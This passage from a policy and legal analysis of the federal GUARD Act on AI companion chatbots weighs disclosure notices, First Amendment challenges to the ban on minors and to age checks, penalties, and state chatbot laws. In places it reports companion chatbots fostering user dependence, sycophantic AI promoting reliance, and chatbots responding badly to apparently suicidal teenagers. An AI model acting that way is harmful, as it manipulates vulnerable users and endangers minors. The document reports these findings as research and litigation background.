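Some evidence supports the milder version of this argument, but much less supports the warning about suicide. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else." *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts by Character.AI users, found that a chatbot's artificial nature could itself cause pain. These accounts show that knowing a chatbot is not human can hurt, but not that a reminder makes the pain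 worse.

Other research suggests that disclosures have some effect. People revealed more about themselves to a chatbot when researchers presented it as human, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. The effect was modest, but it is evidence against the idea that people always confide more in what they believe is a machine. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people liked simulated chatbots less, and had less confidence in them, when the chatbots gave disclaimers or mentioned being AI. Those participants were rating simulated chatbots, not companions they had talked to for months.

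Lower trust doesn't necessarily change behavior. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) cites a study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Diep cites an experiment in which warning people beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce their trust in a chatbot with an authoritative style. That result suggests the GUARD Act's notice about professional services may not work either, because it also relies on a general warning to offset confident answers.

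None of these studies tested a reminder every 30 minutes. Neuroscience News reports that researchers who studied people's accounts of chatbot addiction think reminders within the chat could help. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. For now, the committee's decision to keep the opening notice and drop the fixed timer is reasonable, because the notice informs the people most likely to be mistaken and the timer would have interrupted users in distress as often as everyone else.

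A chatbot's behavior probably matters more than its notices. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which a relationship-seeking AI increased every measure of users' attachment, including how understood they felt and how much they relied on it. The bill addresses this behavior directly for minors through the companion ban, but relies on notices for adults.

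### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things, not just its power to silence them. A chatbot company could argue that section 5(c) forces it to insert the government's message into its users' conversations. (The companion ban and the age checks raise separate free-speech questions.)

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what a private speaker must say, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply a more lenient test to factual disclosures in commerce. That test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial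 information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

The government would argue that the GUARD Act's notices are similar, because they tell customers what a product is and what it doesn't do. A company could reply that a chatbot's stories and conversations are not advertisements. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court refused to apply a lenient test to a law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors how much of the money they had raised went to charity. It reasoned that the disclosure was inseparable from fully protected speech. But it said a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, which is similar to requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a chatbot.

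The notice that a chatbot is not human should therefore have a good chance in court. It is short, true and hard to dispute, and it prevents deception, especially on the telephone or in a messaging app, where people may expect a human. Dropping the 30-minute reminder made the requirement less burdensome and easier to defend.

A company's best argument against the notice comes from *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a 2018 case about pregnancy centers that opposed abortion. California required unlicensed centers to post a 29-word notice, in as many as 13 languages in some areas, that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Supreme Court found that this rule would probably fail even the lighter test, partly because the state had not shown that women were unaware that the centers were unlicensed. Users of an app that advertises "AI girlfriends" presumably know that they aren't talking to a human. However,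 the Court also objected that California had singled out a narrow group of speakers, whereas section 5(c) covers nearly all public chatbots.

The bans on claiming to be human or licensed mainly prohibit false statements rather than requiring true ones. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial claims, so a company would have little defense if its chatbot gave a patient an invented license number. It would have a much better defense if the government penalized it for a fictional surgeon in a story the user had requested.

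The notice about professional services is the most vulnerable of the four duties to a court challenge. It may be untrue for the clinic's chatbot and is at least debatable for an assistant that explains test results, so a court might not consider it "purely factual and uncontroversial." It also tells users to consult a professional, which is a recommendation rather than a fact about the product. The notice must appear in every conversation and then at intervals, whatever the subject. Congress could make it much easier to defend by requiring it only when a user asks for medical, legal, financial or psychological help, and by exempting services that licensed professionals supervise.

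## Whether the bill would survive a First Amendment challenge

Of the GUARD Act's provisions, courts are most likely to strike down the ban on AI companions for minors, and if they did, they would probably strike down the age checks too. The criminal offenses and most of the disclosure duties are easier to defend. These are predictions, because nobody can challenge the bill in court until it becomes law, and judges have disagreed about similar state laws.

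Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that bans on AI companions for minors restrict speech because of its content and would fail the strictest constitutional test. ITIF also doubts that the bill would hold up in court. Spelled out, the critics' argument has five premises:

1. A conversation with a chatbot involves protected speech, either the company's or the user's.
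2. Minors have free-speech rights too.
3. Age checks burden adults' access to that speech and threaten their anonymity.
4. The companion ban depends on what a chatbot says, so courts must apply strict scrutiny.
5. Congress could protect minors by less restrictive means.

A court could strike down the ban on minors without accepting the third premise, which is about adults. The case against the ban depends on the other four premises.

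### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

A judge who reviews a law that limits speech first decides how strong the government's justification must be. Justice Clarence Thomas described three levels in the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornography websites:

- **Strict scrutiny** applies to laws that target speech because of what it says. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal. Few laws pass.
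- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to laws that burden speech only incidentally or without regard to its content. The law must advance an important goal unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
- **Rational-basis review** applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as obscenity. Any conceivable rational reason is enough.

For example, a city's ban on all loudspeakers in a park after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny. A ban on only those loudspeakers that played political speeches would face strict scrutiny, and the city would have to explain why a general limit on volume was not enough.

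### Premise 1: chatbot conversations involve protected speech

The best-known ruling on this question came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, as reported in Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The company had argued that the First Amendment protects speech, whether or not a human being is the speaker. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), Conway replied that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the software that writes a chatbot's replies.)

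The ruling was narrower than Akin Gump's title suggests. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage." She also found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' messages and that the company could assert that right for them, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that some courts are less receptive to this right. Other judges don't have to follow the order, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

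Free-speech advocates think Conway got it wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* page calls her analysis "cursory," and the American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls her answer unfortunate. The dispute has since resumed in another case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit. No appeals court appears to have decided the question yet.

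The company's own First Amendment claim is uncertain because its staff don't choose the chatbot's words. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves content decisions to an AI tool. A chatbot company could reply that it trains the model and writes the character's instructions, much as a game studio sets the rules for scenes it never sees.

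The users' claim is stronger. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist literature from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, not those of the foreign publishers. A teenager who talks to a chatbot writes messages as well as receiving them. The first premise is therefore probably true, even if a chatbot has no rights and its maker's rights are limited.

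However, a company may not be able to rely on its young users' rights. In the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a case about Ohio's social media law, two of the three judges held that NetChoice could not assert children's rights. Judge Eric Clay reasoned that NetChoice's members profit from holding children's attention, even when that harms the children. A company that offers companion chatbots could face the same objection. Teenagers or parents could avoid it by bringing their own lawsuit, as a student group has done over a Texas law on app stores.

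### Premise 2: minors have free-speech rights too

The main precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18. The Supreme Court struck the law down and held that a state's power to protect children does not include "a free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed."

The Court noted that the country had a long tradition of keeping sexual material from children but no similar tradition for violent stories, and it refused to create a new exception. California argued that games were different because players take part in the action. The Court replied that good books also draw readers into the story. It also found that California's studies showed at best a small correlation between violent games and aggression, and no direct causal link to harm.

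Unlike a game, a companion adapts to one child, responds to that child's secrets and may say that it loves them. These differences may help the government prove harm, but they don't remove minors' right to free speech. The GUARD Act is also stricter than California's law in that it gives parents no way to allow a companion, whereas parents could still buy a violent game for their child under California's law.

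Justice Thomas dissented in *Brown*, arguing that the First Amendment, as originally understood, gave no one a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Of the judicial views, his is the most favorable to restrictions on minors, but it supports parental control more clearly than it supports a ban that applies even when parents consent.

### Premise 3: age checks burden adults

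Supporters of age checks rely mainly on the Supreme Court's *Paxton* decision of June 27, 2025. A Texas law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Six justices upheld it. Thomas reasoned in three steps:

- Minors have no right to see material that is obscene for minors, although adults may see it.
- The power to keep such material from minors includes the ordinary means of doing so, such as asking for proof of age. States also require it for alcohol and guns.
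- Adults therefore have no right to avoid the check. The burden on them is incidental, so intermediate scrutiny applies.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by two colleagues. According to SCOTUSblog, she wanted to apply strict scrutiny because the law hinders adults' access to lawful speech based on its content.

The reasoning extends easily to chatbots that offer sexual role-play, but less easily to most other companion chatbots. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old it missed her has not said anything obscene, even by the standard for minors. If she has a right to that conversation, the government can't rely on a power to forbid it to justify checking everyone's age.

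Two analyses therefore treat *Paxton* as a limited decision. AEI (2025) stresses its "narrowness," and Eidelman, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, calls it "a departure, but not a roadmap." America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* disagrees. It cites Thomas's more general statements about the means a government may use to carry out its powers, and argues that recent cases show the Court moving toward a narrower view of free speech. But the argument about means helps the GUARD Act only if Congress may keep minors away from AI companions, which is the main question in dispute.

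In some respects, the bill would also be harder to defend than the Texas law, even under intermediate scrutiny. Texas required an age check before a visitor saw the material. The bill would also require users to have an account and companies to verify them again periodically. Conversations with an AI companion are often more revealing than a visit to a website, so EFF's concern about anonymity carries more weight here. The government could answer that the bill allows pseudonyms and lets a company get just a yes or no from an outside age checker.

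There is little doubt that the checks burden adults. Whether the burden is unconstitutional depends mostly on whether the ban itself is valid.

### Premise 4: the ban depends on what a chatbot says

Under the committee text, a chatbot counts as a companion partly because of the messages it writes. A judge would have to read the conversations to decide whether the chatbot expressed lasting affection, discussed the user's feelings or claimed to be a fictional character. Critics say this makes the ban content-based.

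The government could cite *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), which upheld a distinction between signs advertising something on the same site and signs advertising something elsewhere. An official had to read a sign to classify it, but the Supreme Court held that this alone did not make the rule content-based. Similarly, the bill applies to a companion whether it talks about football or religion. The bill also lacks the kind of exemption that has counted against some state laws in court. A Texas court applied strict scrutiny to a children's online safety law that exempted services for news, sports and commerce, according to Venable's *Laws Regulating Minors' Access to Social Media Face First Amendment Scrutiny* (2025). Judge Clay found Ohio's law content-based partly because it exempted comments on news sites.

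But affection, unlike a sign's location, is part of a message. According to the bill's findings, companions spread harmful content and manipulate minors' emotions, so the harm comes largely from how young people react to the words. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Court held that the government can't make a speech restriction content-neutral by pointing to listeners' reactions. Courts are therefore more likely than not to apply strict scrutiny to the ban.

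#### The reply that the bill regulates a product

Supporters can respond that the bill regulates a product's design, much as safety laws regulate toys. On this view, a chatbot's constant availability, memory and tendency to agree with the user are design features that keep teenagers engaged, and its words are just how those features work.

A California case gives this argument some support. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block the state's limits on personalized social media feeds for minors. The judge considered such feeds a "mirror" of users' interests, not free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the ruling for treating a decision to block a post as expression but not a decision to recommend one. A companion also mirrors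 its user, but it is harder to describe as a mere sorting tool because it writes new sentences, while a feed arranges posts that other people wrote.

The committee also weakened this reply by replacing a definition based on a chatbot's design with one based on its behavior. The new definition is narrower, which helps the bill in other ways, but it looks more like a rule about speech. A ban on sending minors unprompted messages that urge them to return to the app would be easier to defend as a design rule, because it would apply whatever the messages said.

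### Premise 5: Congress could protect minors by less restrictive means

The government would have little trouble showing a compelling interest, because the Supreme Court has long recognized one in protecting minors' physical and psychological well-being, and the bill's findings include this interest. But under strict scrutiny, the government must also show that the law would address a real problem.

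How much proof a court would require is uncertain. In *Brown*, the Court wanted more than a weak correlation. In the Ohio case, Judge Clay accepted evidence linking social media to depression and poor body image, including findings by the US Surgeon General, even though much of it didn't prove causation. Congress has less research on companions to cite. The one study that followed adolescents over time found that dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. The government's best evidence would be the transcripts in the families' lawsuits and the tests in which companions responded badly to apparently suicidal teenagers. A judge might demand less statistical proof when the possible harm is a child's death.

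The harder task is to show that nothing milder would work. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down limits on sexual cable channels because the government had not proved that letting each household block them would be ineffective. Critics of the GUARD Act can suggest several alternatives:

- requiring a parent's consent before a minor uses a companion
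- giving parents better controls and more information about the conversations, as ITIF recommends
- banning sexual and self-harm content for minors without banning companions altogether
- applying the full ban only to younger children

The government could reply that parents often don't know what to look for. Juliana Peralta's parents learned about her chatbot conversations two years after her death, and ChatGPT's parental alerts failed in Common Sense Media's tests. Judge Clay accepted a similar argument when he found that telling Ohio parents about existing controls would not be enough. But the law he was defending lets children use social media with a parent's permission. He called that requirement a "marginal burden," a description that does not fit a complete ban. Congress would need to explain why requiring parental consent would not protect teenagers from companion chatbots.

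Supporters also point out that the committee text is narrower than the introduced text. Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* argues that the introduced bill would unconstitutionally bar minors from services like ChatGPT. That criticism has some merit because the original definition of a companion was broad. The committee text is easier to defend because it leaves minors more ways to get information and spares most adults an age check. Under strict scrutiny, however, a court would compare the law with practical alternatives rather than with the earlier draft.

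Parental consent is the most obvious alternative to the ban, and the bill's supporters have not explained why it would not work. On current evidence, the ban would probably fail strict scrutiny for nonsexual companions.

### How courts have treated similar laws

Trial judges have often blocked state laws that limit minors' use of social media. *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (Kalau, 2026) reports that the judge thought NetChoice was likely to win its First Amendment case. Judge John Gerrard blocked Nebraska's age-check and parental-consent requirements but allowed a dashboard that lets parents monitor a minor's account (*Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, MediaPost, 2026). His ruling supports the critics who prefer parental controls to bans.

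Appeals courts have recently ruled more favorably for the states, often because of how NetChoice brought its cases. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff asks a court to strike down an entire law. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the plaintiff in a free-speech case must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. NetChoice lost in Georgia because it named only some of the websites the law covered and didn't address the full range of the law's effects, as Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explains. The court did not decide whether Georgia could constitutionally apply the law to any particular site.

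The Ohio decision is also a weaker precedent than its result suggests. Judge Clay applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law, but no other judge joined that reasoning. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not supported its facial challenge, and Judge Kevin Ritz would have struck the law down. Calvert (2026) calls the outcome an unusual setback for NetChoice in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*. In October the group signaled that it would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

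In Texas, a trial judge ruled in December 2025 that a law requiring age checks in app stores was unconstitutional. An appeals court suspended that ruling, and Justice Samuel Alito, in two one-sentence orders, declined to intervene (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026), and orders this short are weak evidence of who will win.

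| State law | Main requirement | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, sexual websites | Proof that visitors are adults | Upheld by the Supreme Court, June 2025 |
| Mississippi, social media | Age checks and parental consent | Supreme Court left it in force during the lawsuit, August 2025 |
| Virginia, social media | One-hour default limit for under-16s | Blocked during the lawsuit, February 2026 |
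| Ohio, social media | Parental consent for under-16s | Upheld on appeal, June 2026; NetChoice preparing a Supreme Court petition |
| Nebraska, social media | Age checks and parental consent | Both blocked, June 2026 |
| Texas, app stores | Age checks and parental consent | In force during the lawsuits, July 2026 |
| California, social media | Limits on personalized feeds for minors | Judge declined to block it, August 2026 |
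| Georgia, social media | Age checks for all; parental consent for under-16s | Facial challenge rejected on appeal, October 2026 |

In the Mississippi case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed to leave the law in force but wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. A law can therefore stay in force for years before a court strikes it down.

None of these laws bans minors from chatbots, and no court appears to have ruled on one that does. The decisions suggest that a challenge to the whole GUARD Act would be difficult. A trade group would have to describe everything the bill covers, from romantic chatbots to talking game characters, and show how the bill affects each. The maker of a storytelling app could instead bring an as-applied challenge, which would ask a court to block the ban only for that app. That would be easier to win but would leave the ban in place for others.

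### Vagueness

A law can also be unconstitutional because people can't tell what it forbids. In the Ohio case, Judge Clay explained that a vague law can fail to give fair notice and can let officials enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this rule more strictly to laws that affect speech, because people may stay silent to be safe. They are more lenient when the penalties are civil and the law covers only people with a guilty state of mind.

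EFF's complaint that the committee text is vague is strongest for products that only arguably count as companions, such as a friendly tutor, whose maker could claim not to know that the ban applied. The maker of an AI girlfriend could hardly claim that. The companion rules carry only civil penalties, which helps the government's defense, but the lack of any requirement to prove a guilty state of mind weakens it.

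Judge Clay rejected a vagueness challenge to Ohio's law because the law was not vague in every application. He noted, for example, that Goodreads openly expects teenagers to use its book site. The GUARD Act would easily pass that test because its definition plainly covers romantic chatbots. But the Supreme Court said in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) that a law can be unconstitutionally vague even if it clearly covers some conduct. A court that followed *Johnson* more closely could find the Act's definition too vague.

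The age-check rules raise a similar question because they allow any "commercially reasonable method" that can identify adults. A trial judge in Georgia found the same phrase unconstitutionally vague in that state's law. The appeals court reversed because NetChoice had never made that argument, without deciding whether the judge was right. The phrase should cause less trouble in the GUARD Act, because a company wanting certainty could use one of the four methods the bill names.

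### How each provision would fare

A court could uphold the companion ban for some products but not others. A service devoted to erotic role-play resembles the websites in *Paxton*, so the government could probably bar minors from it. The ban is much harder to defend for an app whose characters tell adventure stories or one that helps a shy teenager practice conversation. A court that accepted the product-design argument might uphold the ban for more products.

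The age checks are justified only if the ban they enforce is constitutional. If Congress may not keep minors away from a storytelling companion, it has no good reason to require adults to prove their age before using it.

**The sexual content offense** is mostly safe, because *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) lets the government keep minors from material that is obscene for them. But the Texas law in *Paxton* covered only material without serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors, while the offense covers erotic descriptions even when they have such value. A company could therefore object that the offense covers a sex scene in a serious novel. It could also argue that fear of prosecution would lead companies to make general-purpose chatbots refuse lawful erotica to adults. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Court held that a state can't limit adults to reading what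 is fit for children.

**The self-harm and violence offense** became easier to defend when the committee removed the words "encourages" and "promotes." In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that banned encouraging or advising suicide, but upheld the part that banned assisting it. "Solicits, induces, or coerces" is closer to conduct that governments may punish. The First Amendment doesn't protect requests to commit a crime, although suicide is generally not a crime. A company might also object to the recklessness standard, since courts usually require proof of intent to punish someone for inciting violence. The offense protects only minors and targets very dangerous messages, so it would have a good chance of surviving even strict scrutiny.

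The disclosure duties fall under a different body of law, the law on compelled speech. The notice that a chatbot is not human should survive, but the notice about professional services is more likely to be struck down.

### Why the bill has a severability clause

The committee added a clause (Section 8) that keeps the rest of the law in effect if a court finds one provision unconstitutional. If a provision is unconstitutional only for some people or circumstances, it still applies in all other cases.

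Drafters usually add a severability clause when they expect a lawsuit. Courts often keep the valid parts of a law without one, but a clear instruction to do so makes this more likely. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an unconstitutional exception from a law on automated phone calls and kept the rest.

The severability clause should preserve the criminal offenses and the disclosure duties if the companion ban fell, because they don't depend on it. The clause could also preserve the ban for erotic chatbots if a court struck it down for storytelling apps. But it can't fully separate the ban from the age checks. The ban applies only when an age check identifies a minor, so it would have no effect without the checks. If the ban fell and the checks remained, adults would have to prove their age to use a service that was also open to children.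 A court that struck down either one would probably strike down both.

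## Who would enforce the bill, and how it fits with state laws

Under the committee text, only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties from a company that broke the companion ban, the age-check rules or the disclosure duties. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but not to impose a penalty, and families would have no right to sue under the Act. Twelve states have passed their own chatbot laws, some of which let families sue. The committee text would preserve state laws that are "at least as protective" as the federal one.

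### How the committee changed enforcement

The committee more than doubled the maximum civil penalty but removed or narrowed several other powers, according to the two versions of the bill reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor.

| | Introduced text | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |
| Investigations | The US Attorney General may issue subpoenas, administer oaths and compel documents or testimony | No express powers |
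| Regulations | Any that are "necessary to carry out this Act" | None that impose a requirement "not expressly authorized" by the Act |
| Suits by state attorneys general | Court orders over any violation of the Act | Court orders over violations of sections 5 and 6 (age checks, disclosures and the companion ban) or of regulations under them |

Civil penalties would be easier to obtain than the criminal fines. The Justice Department would normally have to show only that a violation was more likely than not, and section 7 doesn't require proof that the company knew about it. The department could also ask a court to order compliance and restitution, which might mean refunding users' subscriptions.

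Without the subpoena power, the department would have more trouble finding violations. Before filing a civil suit, it would depend mostly on complaints, whistleblowers and public tests. A test can show that a chatbot lacks its opening notice, but outsiders can't easily tell how many minors get past an age check or how long a company keeps copies of IDs. Once it sued, the department could demand documents like any other party. It could also use a grand jury to investigate a suspected crime, although secrecy rules usually keep civil lawyers from using what the grand jury learns.

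The limits on regulations could leave some of the bill's vague terms unresolved. The Attorney General could probably issue a rule explaining what it means to "freeze" an account. A rule that made companies delete IDs within seven days would be easier to challenge, because the committee text only bars them from keeping the data longer than reasonably necessary. A company could argue that a fixed deadline, or a maximum error rate for face scans, is a new requirement that Congress didn't authorize.

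The bill doesn't require the Attorney General to issue any rules. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, which would be June 29, 2027 if the president signed it on December 31, 2026. Federal agencies often need longer than that to publish a draft rule, consider comments and issue a final version. Companies might therefore have to choose an age-checking method before they knew whether the government would accept it.

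### How to count violations

Suppose a company lets 1,000 people use an AI companion without checking their ages. If each unverified account counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is 1,000 × $250,000, or $250 million, up from $100 million under the introduced text. But if the company's failure to set up an age check counts as a single violation, the maximum is $250,000.

The bill doesn't specify which count is right. It says each violation "shall be considered a separate violation" but doesn't define a single violation. The wording of the age-check rules favors counting accounts, since the duty to freeze existing accounts applies "with respect to each user account" and the check on new users applies whenever someone creates an account.

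The disclosure duties could produce even larger totals, because a chatbot must identify itself at the start of "each conversation". If a software error removed the notice from 10,000 conversations, a government lawyer could count each one as a violation and calculate $2.5 billion in penalties. The data-security rules have no obvious unit for counting violations, so a breach that exposed 70,000 IDs might count as one violation or 70,000.

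Courts rarely impose totals like these. In a 1981 case against Reader's Digest over misleading promotional mailings, a federal appeals court accepted that each of nearly 18 million letters was a separate violation but upheld a total penalty of $1.75 million, about ten cents a letter. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines. But the committee text doesn't list factors for judges to weigh, so a company would find it hard to predict its penalty. The theoretical maximum would also give the government an advantage in settlement talks.

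### State attorneys general and families

A state attorney general could sue on behalf of residents in federal or state court. If an app let teenagers use its companions without checking their ages, the court could order the company to start checking, and could punish it for contempt if it disobeyed. The state would not have to notify the Justice Department first or wait for it to act, but only the department could collect civil penalties under the Act.

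States could still seek money under their own laws, as the eight states suing OpenAI are doing, and families could still bring injury claims under state law. The Act might help families with those claims, because in many states they can use a company's breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. The committee text doesn't include a federal claim for damages, and federal courts rarely infer a right to sue that Congress did not write into a law.

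### California's SB 243

California's first companion chatbot law, *SB 243* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, some video-game characters and some voice assistants.

A company must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone, adult or child, unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish its details online. From July 2027, companies must report the number of these referrals each year.

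The law as enacted in 2025 added three duties toward users whom a company knows to be minors:

- tell them that they are talking to AI
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The minimum makes it practical to sue over a harm that is hard to value in dollars. The GUARD Act has no similar right to sue or crisis protocol, although its criminal offenses would punish companies whose chatbots urge minors to hurt themselves.

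### Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, which the legislature named after Adam Raine. It replaces SB 243's three duties toward known minors with much more detailed rules. The old duties end on January 1, 2027, but most of the new rules don't start until July 1, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). For those six months, California apparently won't require the three-hour reminders.

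Companies must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. For minors, the default settings must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some qualifications for users aged 16 and 17. The defaults must also limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

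Under California's chatbot law, a company that concludes a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent can choose between alerting a parent whose account is linked to the child's and offering the child an easy connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, instead described alerting parents as mandatory when a chatbot detects such a threat, and reported that OpenAI supports the law.

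California will require large companies to hire independent auditors to check the child safety of their companion chatbots, with the first audits due by 2029. No other US law requires such audits, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A violation affecting 1,000 children could therefore bring a penalty of up to $5 million if negligent or $15 million if intentional. That is far less than the GUARD Act's possible $250 million, but California's law is clearer about how to calculate the total. Children who suffer actual harm from breaches of the main protections, or parents acting for them, can also sue for damages.

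#### A ban compared with safeguards

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. According to a California State Assembly analysis, he promised to build on SB 243 instead, so that young people could use AI safely.

The resulting law probably covers more chatbots than the GUARD Act's ban would. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes that California's definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, so it probably includes some general-purpose assistants. The definition in the GUARD Act's committee text depends on whether a chatbot actually simulates a relationship or emotional interaction. A 15-year-old could keep using a general assistant under both if it didn't behave like a companion, but California's time limits might apply to it.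 If the teenager wanted a chatbot boyfriend, California would require the company to try to prevent romantic interaction, while the GUARD Act would bar the teenager from using the product.

A ban doesn't protect a minor who gets past the age check, because the company then treats that user as an adult. Safeguards could also fail, as ChatGPT's parental alerts did in Common Sense Media's tests, while the minor is still talking to the chatbot.

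### Chatbot laws in other states

In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws in June 2026. By September, Hawaii had become the twelfth. Tobey and colleagues report that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force and that the other nine start in 2027. The table shows some of the main differences outside California.

| State law | Main duties and remedies | Start |
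|---|---|---|
| New York | Reminders every three hours for all users; crisis referrals; state penalties of up to $15,000 a day | In force |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults; crisis referrals; limits on manipulating minors; private suits | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Reminders every three hours for minors; crisis referrals; private suits | January 1, 2027 |
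| Idaho, S 1297 | Reminders every three hours for minors; crisis referrals; closely follows Nebraska's law | July 1, 2027 |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | Reminders every three hours for minors; crisis referrals | July 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | Reminders every three hours for all users; crisis referrals; age estimation | 2027 |
| Connecticut | Reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults; crisis duties that extend to harm to others | 2027 |

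The reminder intervals come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), which also found that most of the laws restrict what a companion chatbot may say to a minor, for example by barring sexual content or emotional manipulation. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Washington State bars chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors or asking for gifts to keep a relationship going.

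Washington and Oregon, like California, let people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. A Washington court can award up to three times a person's actual damages, with a $25,000 cap (Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*). New York relies on its attorney general, who can seek a daily penalty (Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). A year-long violation could cost about $5.5 million if the court applied the penalty once per day, regardless of how many people used the chatbot.

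### The clause that preserves state laws

Under section 7(e) of the committee text, the Act would not affect the enforcement of a state law that is "at least as protective of users of artificial intelligence chatbots" as the Act. The introduced text had the same clause.

The effect on weaker state laws is less clear. A company could argue that Congress, by protecting only the stronger laws, meant to displace the rest. A state could reply that the clause doesn't displace anything, so the ordinary rules of preemption apply. Under those rules, federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. The state's reading fits the clause's wording better, and it would leave most chatbot laws in force, because a company could bar minors from its AI companions and still send adults the reminders their state requires.

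The dispute would matter if a family sued under SB 243 because a companion app had no crisis protocol when their 16-year-old became suicidal. The company might argue that California's law is less protective because it lets minors use companions at all. The family could answer that the GUARD Act requires no crisis protocol and wouldn't let them collect damages. The clause also refers to "users," not just minors, and California's protocol protects suicidal adults, whom the federal ban wouldn't help.

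A judge could compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time. Comparing them as a whole would mean deciding whether excluding minors protects them better than making chatbots safer for them, a question researchers can't yet answer. Comparing one provision at a time would be easier, and the crisis protocol would remain in force because it adds a protection the federal law lacks.

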